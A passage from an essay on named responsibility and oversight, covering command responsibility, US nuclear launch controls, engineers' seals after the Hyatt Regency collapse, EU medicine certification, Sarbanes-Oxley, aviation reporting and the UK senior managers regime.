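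3. **Failure to prevent or punish.** The commander did not take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within his or her power to prevent or stop the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Commanders cannot protect themselves simply by asking for no reports, because the standard includes what they "should have known." Civilian superiors get more protection, since the prosecution must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

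### The Bemba acquittal

Jean-Pierre Bemba led the MLC, a Congolese political movement with its own troops. In October 2002 he sent some of them into the Central African Republic, where they murdered, raped and looted until the following March. In 2016 three ICC judges unanimously convicted him as their commander, and he received 18 years in prison. The Appeals Chamber acquitted him in June 2018 by three votes to two, as International Justice Monitor (2018) reports.

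Part of the problem was how precisely the prosecution had to identify the crimes. According to the ICC's *Non-authoritative summary of appeal judgment* (2018), the conviction could appear to cover every such crime by MLC soldiers over more than four months, across more than 600,000 square kilometres. The majority read it as covering only the specific acts the trial judges had found proved, and held that some of those were outside the charges.

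The majority also found serious errors in how the trial judges assessed what Bemba had done to stop the crimes. He had set up inquiries and put some soldiers on trial, which the trial judges considered inadequate. The majority said that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on a remote commander with troops in a foreign country. It also said that an accused person must be told the factual basis for the claim that he did too little.

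Amnesty International's *Making Sense of Command Responsibility* criticises both the majority's reasoning about these measures and the trial judges' application of Article 28. Better charges and a better-reasoned conviction might have survived, so the acquittal is not a pure test of the rule. It does show how much a prosecutor has to prove. The conviction failed even though the trial judges had found that Bemba knew about the crimes, which Murphy had found missing in Yamashita's case.

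Distance from the crimes counted against Eichmann but helped Bemba. Eichmann could organise deportations from an office, whereas investigating soldiers is harder from another country. But Bemba had chosen to send troops to a place where he would have trouble supervising them. Thompson holds that leaders answer for failures they should have known were probable. On that view, Bemba's decision to send the troops deserves as much scrutiny as the inquiries that followed.

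## Nuclear launch: two keys and one decision-maker

The United States keeps 400 nuclear missiles in underground silos in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. Only the president can order their launch, but carrying out the order normally takes at least four officers in two separate control centres. Since Nuremberg, soldiers have been expected by law to refuse a manifestly criminal order. But these officers would have a few minutes to act and would know almost nothing about the president's reasons for the launch.

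### From the president to the silo

Each squadron of 50 missiles has five control centres, with two officers on duty in each. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how an order would reach these officers and what they would do.

1. The president contacts a military command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, and gives a code from a card called the "biscuit". This guards against an impostor.
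2. The command centre sends the crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the attack plan, the launch time, and codes to authenticate the order and unlock the missiles. Sending the unlocking codes with the order makes it hard for a crew to start a war by itself.
3. Each crew opens a safe and checks the message against the codes on a sealed card, which guards against a forged order.
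4. At the set time, both officers in a crew turn their keys together. This guards against one officer acting alone.
5. The key turn sends a "launch vote" to the missiles, which need votes from two crews. This guards against a pair of officers who conspire, or one who forces the other to help.

The missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive the order, and nobody can call them back.

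In Cold War launch control centres, the two key switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not reach both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Both officers carried pistols, but one who shot the other and took the second key still could not have turned both keys at the same time.

The paired keys apply the *two-person rule*, which requires two authorised people to carry out a task together. The U.S. Air Force also uses the rule for more routine work. For example, when it can't electronically authenticate the status of a silo, a two-person team has to guard the site and report on its security at least every four hours.

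These precautions have sometimes been weaker than they sound. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the 1970s, worked out how to launch at least 150 missiles without authorisation, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011).

### Making refusal ineffective

The voting rule is also meant to let other centres override one that tries to block an authorised launch, as Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article. Two votes out of five are enough, so the missiles would still launch if all six officers in three of the crews refused. To stop the launch, at least one officer in each of four crews would have to refuse.

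Suppose, for illustration, that each officer independently has a 10% chance of refusing a genuine order. A given crew then votes to launch 81% of the time, but the squadron launches 99.4% of the time. Even if the chance of refusal is 30%, the squadron launches 80% of the time. Now suppose that one officer in a thousand would turn the key without an order. The chance that two whole crews would do so is about one in 100 billion, even before counting the codes they would need. (Officers who share their training and can talk to each other are not really independent, so the true figures must be less lopsided.)

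Feaver (2017), testifying to the Senate, described this as a balance between "always" and "never". The weapons should always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, and a measure that helps with one aim can undermine the other. The voting rule helps with both, but only by treating a refusal as a technical fault, such as a broken cable. According to Wiese, the Air Force's reliability programme likewise screens out crew members who might launch without an order and those who might not turn their keys when ordered.

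If all five crews vote to launch, no single officer's vote is decisive. But every officer knows they took part, unlike a soldier whose rifle may hold a blank. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports from a demonstration in California that the crew confirm each action aloud from a checklist. In the older centres, a light on the commander's panel came on as each missile launched. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls a midnight message ordering his crew to prepare to fire dozens of missiles. They knew what the keys were for as they took them out with the codes and strapped themselves into their chairs.

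An investigator could also find out who had acted, which the Army's random racking of rifles made impossible. The equipment has to distinguish between control centres to count votes from two of them, and the duty roster, if it survived, would name the pair on duty at each.

### The president's sole authority

The president alone decides whether a nuclear launch is a good idea, under a policy called *sole authority*. The officers' checks do not cover that question. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike, and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, said in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) that a president could go ahead even if everyone else in the room thought it was a bad idea.

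Sole authority began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman learned that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. He told the generals not to drop it without his express permission. The National Security Council wrote the policy down in 1948. Like the keys, it was meant to stop soldiers from using the weapons without authority, and having one decision-maker works well for that purpose. Dumbacher observes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that would-be reformers now worry instead about an unwise first strike that the president has properly authorised.

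The law offers some protection against that. Members of the military must refuse an illegal order, and a strike has to satisfy the laws of war. But Knight-Boyle points out that a crew in a bunker can't judge this, because the message doesn't include the president's reasons for the strike. Only the senior officers at the command centre and the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would know enough to object. Robert Kehler, a former head of the command, said he would ask the president what was going on, and couldn't imagine his colleagues replying "You got it, boss," though he conceded that this was theoretically possible. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would be more likely to lead to a changed order than a refusal.

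The legal check is also weakest when a president is most likely to consider a launch. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle he was not very worried about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day, but saw much less protection against one who is erratic during a war, when more strikes can be lawful. If missiles seem to be on their way, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide.

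Officials have occasionally improvised a further check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to consult him or the Secretary of State before acting on a nuclear order. General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, asked to be called in similar circumstances near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Officers would have had no duty to wait for either man's approval. Wellerstein (2017) argues in *The President and the Bomb, Part III* that hoping the system will fail to work as intended is no real check.

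### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War before he began training as a launch officer in 1973. He told Radiolab that he had been "very satisfied" with the checks on the crews. Then a class discussed pre-emptive strikes, and he realised that nobody had described any checks on the president. He asked the instructor afterwards, who told him to put the question in writing.

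According to Slate, Hering asked how a crew member can know that a launch order is lawful and comes from a sane president. In his own letter, Hering said he was unsure whether he might one day launch weapons because of "an invalid, unlawful order". He wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience".

The Air Force pulled Hering out of training about six days before graduation. His superiors told him he did not need to know the answer. Hering replied that he did, "because I am a human being". When he asked for a different posting, the Air Force withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel and took away his security clearance. After his appeals failed, it made him retire. He became a truck driver and later a counsellor for the Salvation Army. Decades later, he told Slate he would ask the question again.

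The head of Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the missiles, gave a different account. He said Hering had repeatedly promised to turn his key but always added a condition, such as being convinced that the launch was morally necessary. Hering told Radiolab that this was false and that he had only wanted to hear that some check on the president existed.

If the general was right, Hering was claiming a veto for himself, and the Air Force had a serious reason to refuse. Sonya McMullen, a former launch officer, told Radiolab that deterrence fails if an enemy doubts that the United States will respond. But if Hering's account is right, the Air Force could have reassured him by describing a check higher up, without making the crews any less obedient. The most likely reason it didn't is that no such check existed.

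### Fisher's capsule

In 1981, Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who had flown in bombers during the Second World War, proposed a check on the president. An officer follows the president everywhere with a case containing the launch codes. Fisher suggested instead putting the codes in a capsule beside a volunteer's heart and having the volunteer carry a butcher's knife. To launch, the president would have to kill the volunteer personally and cut out the capsule. *The Heart of Deterrence* (Wellerstein, 2012) reprints Fisher's proposal.

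Fisher's argument, with the unstated steps filled in, runs roughly as follows.

1. A nuclear attack would kill tens of millions of people, most of them innocent.
2. The president would order it in a meeting, in jargon such as "SIOP Plan One", without seeing anyone die.
3. Someone deciding at that distance may not grasp what the deaths mean, and may approve an attack that he or she would otherwise reject.
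4. Killing one innocent person by hand would make the president grasp it.
5. Any reason good enough to justify killing tens of millions is good enough to justify killing one more.
6. So the capsule would stop some unjustified launches, and would give a president no good reason to abandon a justified one.

Fisher's friends at the Pentagon were horrified. They said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement, and that "he might never push the button." The first objection is about judgement and the second is about deterrence.

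The capsule would weaken deterrence if enemies came to believe that the president couldn't go through with retaliation. It's hard to say by how much, since even a 50% chance of losing its cities should frighten a government a great deal. The objection is much weaker if the capsule is required only for a first strike, because the president could still retaliate without it. But the objection still has some force, since Dumbacher notes that allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to remain willing to use its own against anyone who inflicts extreme damage on them, and that could mean striking first.

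The other objection is that a president might hold back out of squeamishness rather than judgement. Many people could not amputate a leg even if they knew the patient would otherwise die. Similarly, a president might be right to launch but unable to use the knife. This undermines the sixth step, since a president could abandon a justified launch without a good reason. A callous president, meanwhile, would pass the test easily, and Task & Purpose's *Should Presidents Be Required To Physically Murder An Aide* raises the concern that voters might choose one. The massacre at Józefów also casts doubt on the fourth step, since killing people face to face did not make most of the policemen stop.

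Fisher could answer that jargon distorts judgement too. If both settings introduce errors, it matters which errors are worse. A mistaken first strike cannot be reversed, whereas a president who mistakenly decides against one can usually reconsider the next day. That favours some obstacle before a first strike. The case for the capsule is much weaker under attack, when a delay may let the incoming strike destroy the missiles before they are launched.

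Another objection to the plan is that the president would kill the volunteer only to prove a point to himself. Wellerstein compares the plan to one by the physicist Owen Chamberlain, who suggested that 200 leaders in each superpower send a relative to live in the other. Wellerstein remarks that the idea of hostages sounds abhorrent until one realises that the rest of us are hostages already. That is a fair criticism of nuclear deterrence, but it does not justify killing the volunteer as well.

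The volunteer's consent helps, but only while it lasts. Suppose he changes his mind when the president picks up the knife. If the president may continue, he is no longer a volunteer. If the president must stop, then one frightened man can prevent a nuclear strike by saying no. In that case it would be better to give the power of refusal to someone who understands the military situation, and to leave out the knife. (Task & Purpose reads the proposal as satire, like Jonathan Swift's suggestion that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. As satire it works well, because it does not need a practical answer to this problem.)

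### Confirming an order and vetoing it

A second person can protect against a bad decision by confirming the order or by having a veto over it. Someone who confirms checks that the order is genuine or that the procedure is correct and must then go along with it, while someone with a veto can stop an order even if they accept that it is genuine. You can tell which power someone has by what would happen if they agreed that the president gave the order but refused to carry it out.

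| Person | What they check | What happens if they refuse a genuine order |
|---|---|---|
| Launch officer | That the order is authentic | Their crew casts no vote, but two other crews are enough |
| Senior officer at the command centre | That the caller is the president and the order is lawful | Delay, and perhaps a changed order |
| Secretary of Defense today | Nothing, but may give advice | The launch goes ahead |
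| Secretary of Defense under a 2025 bill | That a first-strike order is valid and lawful | No lawful first strike |

Representative Scott Peters introduced the bill in the last row. Even that bill would create only a limited veto, since a first strike can be lawful and still be a terrible idea. A rival bill from Ed Markey and Ted Lieu would require congressional approval for a first strike, which Congress could refuse for any reason.

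Knight-Boyle doubts that a second approver would work. The Secretary of Defense is unelected, owes the job to the president, and might be dead or unreachable in a crisis. The two might also disagree, leaving the country unable to respond to an attack. An unreachable or dissenting Secretary is a serious problem for retaliation but much less so for a first strike, where failing to act is often the safer mistake. The Secretary's dependence on the president is harder to fix, because a veto does little if the president can dismiss whoever uses it and appoint someone more agreeable. The president can't dismiss Congress, but Congress is slow, and lawyers would argue about what counts as a first strike.

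A rule requiring human involvement can still leave the decision to one person. A president acting alone satisfies the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, who worked on that agreement, describes the president as the final check on the military and its machines. The value of requiring two people, as the EU does for verifying a biometric match, depends on whether the second is free to disagree with the first.

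## Named sign-off in engineering, medicines and aviation

A missile officer checks whether a launch order is genuine, not whether it is a good idea, and two other crews can launch without that officer's vote. Some civilian professions give one named person the harder job of judging the work itself. An engineer must be satisfied with a drawing before sealing it, and a pharmacist must be satisfied with a batch of medicine before certifying it. Nobody may build from the drawing or sell the medicine without that sign-off.

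### What an engineer's seal certifies

US states license professional engineers, and each licensed engineer has a personal seal. In Missouri the seal has the legal force of a signature. The state's statute, as published by FindLaw, makes the engineer personally responsible for the contents of every document that bears the seal, even if another licensed professional drafted it.

An engineer may seal only work done under their *responsible charge*, which the Alabama Administrative Code defines as direct control, personal supervision and legal responsibility. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects (2025) requires the engineer to have and use the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress. The rule exists to prevent "plan stamping", in which an engineer joins a project at the end and stamps the work as it stands.

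A builder who sees the seal therefore knows who is responsible for the drawing and can assume that this person had the power to correct it, though the drawing may still be wrong.

### One rod or two

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people. One had crossed the lobby at the fourth floor, and the other hung directly below it at the second.

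In the original drawings, six long steel rods ran down from the roof. Each passed through a beam under the fourth-floor walkway and continued to a beam under the second-floor walkway, and a nut beneath each beam held it up. Havens Steel, which made the steelwork, used two sets of shorter rods instead. One set hung the fourth-floor beams from the roof, and the other hung the second-floor beams from the fourth-floor beams.

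Call the load that one walkway puts on one rod *W*. Following the load down from the roof shows what changed.

| Place | One continuous rod | Two shorter rods |
|---|---|---|
| Rod just below the roof | 2*W* | 2*W* |
| Nut under the fourth-floor beam | *W* | 2*W* |
| Nut under the second-floor beam | *W* | *W* |

It is as if two people were hanging from a rope and the lower one let go and grabbed the other's ankles. The rope still carries the same weight, but the upper person's hands have to hold twice as much.

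The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) reports that, with the crowds the building code required designers to allow for, a second-floor connection would have carried 20.3 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds) and a fourth-floor connection 40.7 kips.

The original connection, with continuous rods, would also have been too weak, with only about 60% of the strength expected under the code. With the shorter rods, it gave way at 31% of the load that a connection designed to the code should have withstood. The Bureau estimated that 63 people were on the two walkways at the time, and concluded that the walkways could barely hold up their own weight from the day they were built.

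The error in the drawings and the approval of the change of rods both seem to have been necessary for the collapse that evening. The Bureau found that the weak connections would have held if the rods had been continuous. Its figures also imply that a connection built to the code for the original load could have held about 35 kips. The one that failed was carrying about 21 kips, so such a connection would probably have survived the change of rods.

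### How the change got through

The hotel's structural engineering firm was G.C.E. International. Its president, Jack Gillum, put his seal on the drawings, and an employee, Daniel Duncan, ran the project under him. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), a Missouri Court of Appeals decision, describes what happened.

1. Duncan's drawings made the connection look finished. He later testified that he had meant Havens to design it, but the drawings didn't indicate this and left out the loads that Havens would have needed. Havens assumed that he had designed it.
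2. Havens had trouble making the original arrangement and proposed two sets of rods. Duncan agreed without doing the necessary calculations, and assured the architect that the new arrangement was sound.
3. Havens sent back its shop drawings, the detailed drawings for making the parts. A G.C.E. technician asked Duncan about the change, and Duncan said it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The firm's own procedures called for a detailed check of connections like this one, but nobody did it.
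4. During construction the atrium roof collapsed, because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. G.C.E. reported that the walkways were satisfactory. It had checked only the roof steel.

The contractor and the architect also stamped the shop drawings, so three firms approved a connection whose strength nobody had properly calculated. The two firms that could have calculated it each thought the other had.

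### Why Gillum had to answer for it

The state licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the appeal judges upheld this.

Gillum had argued that he could not be held responsible for drawings by Havens's staff, because he had no authority over them. His argument is close to Davies's "fundamental law", that people are accountable only for what they can change. Gillum and Duncan also said that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator.

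The judges replied that the statute overrode custom. At the time, a Missouri engineer who sealed any plan became responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents, and Gillum had attached none. His duty was *non-delegable*, meaning he could hand off the work but remained responsible for it. The judges also noted that the law exempted fabricators' employees from licensing. If responsibility had passed to Havens, it could have ended up with people the board had no power to discipline.

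Gillum's argument is weaker than it looks, even on Davies's terms. Gillum could not direct Havens's draughtsmen, but their drawings needed his firm's approval, so he could have insisted on a calculation, rejected the drawings, or disclaimed responsibility for them.

The penalty did not depend on anyone's death. The engineers objected that one of their mistakes, specifying ordinary rather than high-strength steel for the rods, hadn't caused the collapse, since the rods didn't break. The judges said this was irrelevant because the engineers had breached their duty by the time the building went up with their approval. A third walkway with the same connections stayed up, though it would probably have failed at some point in the building's life. A licensing board that judges the work can discipline an engineer before anything falls, without having to establish who caused what.

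Missouri has since narrowed the rule, in revisions that vLex's *Section 7 Regulations Relating to the Practice of Professionals* (2005) dates to 1999. Engineers are now responsible for the documents they seal, not automatically for the whole project. Someone in Gillum's position might have a better case today over shop drawings he had not sealed.

A later case tested whether an engineer could seal work that someone else had begun. An architect refused to seal his plans for a warehouse until the client paid him an extra $17,000, so the client hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, to finish them. Bird revised the plans, did new structural calculations and sealed every page. The board suspended him for three years because he had not supervised the architect, though nobody had claimed that his plans were substandard. The Supreme Court of Missouri overturned the suspension in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent,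 v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008), holding that the statute "only allocates personal responsibility".

### Sealing work that AI drafted

The court allowed Bird to rely on work he hadn't supervised, partly because another licensed professional had done it. AI software has no professional licence, so an engineer who uses it must presumably supervise its work, just as they must supervise an unlicensed draughtsman's.

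*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a hypothetical case from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), describes an engineer who has AI software draft a set of plans. The engineer gives them a cursory look and passes them to the client, who finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. NSPE's ethics board concluded that the engineer had not kept responsible charge. NSPE's definition of that term excludes people who review drawings afterwards without having taken part in the design.

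The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) goes further in its guidelines on AI. The engineer must be able to reproduce the AI's output independently and must keep records of the AI's inputs and outputs. Requiring independent reproduction would stop engineers from sealing designs they don't understand, but it also rules out designs that only the AI could have produced. That restriction may become a real drawback as the software improves, though it still seems reasonable for a walkway over a hotel lobby.

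### The Qualified Person for medicines

An engineer seals a design once, and a builder may use it for years. In the European Union, somebody has to approve every batch of a medicine. A manufacturer must have at least one *Qualified Person* permanently available, under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001). (New EU pharmaceutical legislation enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of it will not apply until December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).)

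The Qualified Person normally needs a university course of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or biology, and two years' practical experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer. This person certifies each batch in a register, confirming that the manufacturer has made and checked it according to the law and the medicine's authorisation. Inspectors can consult the register for at least five years.

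No single person could check all of this, because a batch may pass through factories in several countries. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the official guide to certification, lists 21 matters that the Qualified Person is responsible for but may delegate, including audits of the factories, the source of the ingredients, the test results and the investigation of anything unusual. The Qualified Person must have continuing assurance that relying on others is "well founded". For example, a Qualified Person who relies on another company's audit of a factory should have access to the supporting documents, and should know of any finding critical to quality before certifying the batch.

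Qualified Persons at different sites can also divide the responsibility, but only in a document that all of them have formally agreed to. The document must state who assesses the effect of any departure from the approved process. Duncan and Havens had no such agreement, and each could keep believing that the other had designed the connection.

A batch of medicine cannot be sold unless a Qualified Person certifies it, so withholding the signature is enough to stop the sale. A missile crew's refusal does not have the same effect, because other crews can launch. An uncertified batch must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site, and the company should have safeguards, such as physical separation, to keep it out of saleable stock.

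The obvious weakness is that the company usually employs the Qualified Person and could replace them with someone more agreeable. The directive makes this harder by requiring the company to give the Qualified Person the facilities to do the job, and to tell the regulator immediately if it replaces them unexpectedly. If the regulator hears that a Qualified Person left the day after refusing a batch, it can ask about that batch. But a manufacturer who has the right qualifications may also take on the role personally, and the Qualified Person is then not independent of the manufacturer.

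Qualified Persons risk their own careers. Member states must enforce their duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. Even with a named Qualified Person, the company that holds the medicine's marketing authorisation remains ultimately responsible for its safety and quality over its lifetime.

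### What a chief executive signs

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law in the United States in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign certificates with each annual and quarterly report. The officers state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. One of the certificates carries criminal penalties. Officers who sign it knowing it is false face up to ten years in prison, or twenty if they do so wilfully.

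Like the Qualified Person, the chief executive signs for other people's work. But a laboratory can test samples from a batch of tablets against a specification. A large company's accounts contain thousands of judgements, such as which customers will pay their bills, and the chief executive sees very few of them being made.

Many chief executives therefore collect *sub-certificates*. Before signing, they ask the heads of divisions to certify their own figures, and those managers may ask the people below them to do the same. The Act does not require this. It can be useful, because it gives a manager in each division a reason to look hard at the numbers and a formal occasion to object. (Regulators of British banks have since required something more permanent, a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for.)

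A stack of sub-certificates is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If 100 managers sign and each independently has a 1% chance of missing an error, there is a 63% chance that at least one has missed an error. If the managers are all under the same pressure to hit a profit target, they may also be wrong at the same time. And a chief executive who holds the certificates can say that everyone below confirmed the figures. That defence would not have helped a Missouri engineer in the 1980s, but it can be a good answer to a charge of *knowingly* signing something false.

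### The HealthSouth prosecution

Richard Scrushy ran HealthSouth, an Alabama-based chain of rehabilitation hospitals, and was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Prosecutors said the company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud and testified against him.

Scrushy said that his subordinates had deceived him. In June 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count, including false certification. Nobody doubted that he had signed, but the prosecution also had to prove what he knew at the time. For that it relied heavily on witnesses who had admitted to fraud and were hoping for lighter sentences.

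The requirement to sign did make one executive hesitate. Weston Smith, the chief financial officer in the summer of 2002, had been involved in the fraud for some time, but he balked at signing the new certificate. His colleagues persuaded him to sign, and he later pleaded guilty to false certification, among other charges. In 2009 an Alabama judge in a shareholders' lawsuit, where the standard of proof is lower, held Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

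Gillum and Scrushy fared differently largely because of what each law required the authorities to prove. Gillum lost his licence partly for Duncan's failures, whether or not he knew about them. Scrushy faced prison, and it is reasonable to demand proof of knowledge before imprisoning someone. A company or legislature that wants to hold signers responsible without such proof probably has to use a milder penalty, such as the loss of a licence or a bonus.

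### Whether blame makes people hide mistakes

Naming someone to blame also gives that person a reason to keep quiet. For example, a pilot might briefly stray from an assigned altitude, with no harm done and only a 5% chance that anyone will find out. If the penalty is a 60-day suspension whether the pilot reports the mistake or is caught, reporting it means a suspension of 60 days, compared with an average of three days for staying quiet. When the pilot stays quiet, others lose the chance to learn why the mistake happened.

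Amy Edmondson expected well-led hospital nursing units to make fewer drug errors, but in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) she found that they had higher recorded rates. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to talk about errors. The study covered only eight units and can't rule out other explanations, but it is a warning against rewarding managers for low error counts.

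The Hyatt engineers had a similar incentive. While investigating the collapse of the atrium roof, they found errors in their own drawings. The owner then asked the same firm to check the rest of the atrium, and they gave it a clean report. The judges attributed this to a cavalier attitude, not fear. Still, an owner should probably have such checks done by engineers who would not lose their licences over what they find.

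### The pilot in command

Every airline flight has a *pilot in command*. US regulations make this pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency, the pilot may break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the decision in writing if the regulator asks. The pilot can also refuse to take off, and has a further incentive to avoid unsafe flights because they would be on board.

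Aviation combines named sign-off with a separate way to admit mistakes. On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

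The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend them, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA cannot punish pilots. It removes the names, returns the identifying part of the form to the sender, and publishes the lessons.

A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it some other way. The protection covers only unintentional violations, not crimes or accidents, and excludes pilots with another violation in the past five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record. In the wrong-altitude example, the pilot now risks almost nothing by reporting but still risks a 60-day suspension by staying silent.

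People in aviation call this approach *just culture*. Under the EU's version, organisations should not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but they should not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Someone still has to decide which category a mistake falls into, and staff will only report mistakes if they trust whoever decides.

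After a plane crash, investigators work separately from the people who assign blame, and an international convention makes prevention the sole purpose of their inquiry. In the United States, lawyers suing for damages cannot use the accident board's conclusions about the cause as evidence, although they can use much of the factual material. Families can still sue the airline and the FAA can still take away a licence, but both have to make their own case. Robin Lee Wascher, the Los Angeles controller who cleared a jet to land on an occupied runway, could therefore explain her mistake to investigators whose job was to prevent similar accidents.

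### Evidence that confidential reporting works

The evidence is clearest that people report more mistakes when it is safe to do so. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. They filed about 980 reports in the following year, compared with about 15 the year before. Controllers presumably did not start making far more mistakes, so nearly all of these incidents would previously have gone unreported.

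It is much harder to show that the reports prevent crashes. Flying on US airlines became far safer after 1976, but over the same decades airlines also got better engines, flight simulators and equipment that warns pilots of mountains and other aircraft. No country ran a comparison in which only some airlines had confidential reporting. The best argument is still the kind of case that led to the scheme, since a warning from the United crew might well have saved the TWA flight. (The reporting duties that some AI laws now impose on developers are a different instrument, because they are compulsory and the reports go to the authorities.)

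Reports also help only if someone acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators searched existing records, including voluntary safety reports, and found 85 occasions over a little more than three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA could have spotted the pattern in its own data, but it had not moved the helicopter route.

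## Named senior managers in British banks

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank must name in advance the executive responsible for each part of its business, such as lending or computer systems. If that part of the bank breaks the rules and the executive did too little to prevent it, regulators can fine or ban them. Regulators assign responsibility by area because much of what goes wrong in a bank is never submitted to anyone for signature, unlike the drawings an engineer seals or the batches of medicine a Qualified Person certifies.

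### Why Parliament wanted names

The regime began in March 2016, but it grew out of the financial crisis of 2008. British banks had failed or needed rescuing, and very few of the people who ran them faced any penalty. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Thompson's work on many hands gives reasons to reject both excuses, but to fine someone, a regulator must also show that the failure happened in an area that person was responsible for.

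According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), confidence in financial regulation was also low at the time. Parliament therefore wrote detailed requirements into the law instead of leaving them to the regulators, and firms have complained about some of those details ever since.

### Functions, statements and maps

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees whether banks are safe and sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how they treat customers and behave in markets. By 2019 the regime had spread from banks across the financial sector.

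The most senior jobs, such as chief executive or head of risk, are called *senior management functions*, and a bank needs a regulator's approval before appointing anyone to one. A catch-all function covers any executive who is the most senior person responsible for some area but holds none of the other functions. This makes it harder for a bank to keep someone powerful out of the regime by giving them an unusual job title.

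Each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out what they answer for. The firm also draws up a *management responsibilities map* showing how the statements fit together, and the map should have no gaps. A map can reveal early on that two people each think the other is doing a job, as at the Hyatt Regency, though only if somebody thinks to put that job on it. (A parliamentary committee recommended that the regulators publish a map of their own, and the FCA applies the regime's principles to its own senior staff.)

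A senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the rules. Managers are not strictly liable for breaches, because a bank can break a rule even when the manager of that area did everything that could be expected. In judging whether a manager's steps were reasonable, the PRA considers factors such as how long they had been in the job and how much time they had to act.

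Below the senior managers, the firm itself must certify every year that staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. Basic conduct rules apply to everyone else except ancillary staff.

### The proposal to make managers prove their innocence

Parliament originally put the burden of proof on senior managers. Under the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, if a bank broke a rule, the senior manager responsible for that area would have been guilty of regulatory misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Such misconduct can lead to a fine or a ban but not to prison. The government dropped the provision in October 2015, before the regime began, so the regulator now has to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps.

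The change matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose a head of trading says she warned a colleague about a dangerous position, but they spoke in a corridor and neither took a note. Under the original proposal, she would have had to prove her case and might well have lost. The regulator now has to show that she did too little, and it may not be able to.

The original version's presumption of guilt had a fair argument behind it, because the manager knows what she did and controls much of the paperwork, while the regulator has to reconstruct it later. But honest managers with poor notes would have lost their cases along with the careless ones, and everybody would have had a reason to document every conversation. The government was also planning to extend the regime to far more firms, many of them small, where the presumption would have been harder to defend.

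### What Carlos Abarca had to answer for

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, explains in detail how he failed to take reasonable steps as a senior manager.

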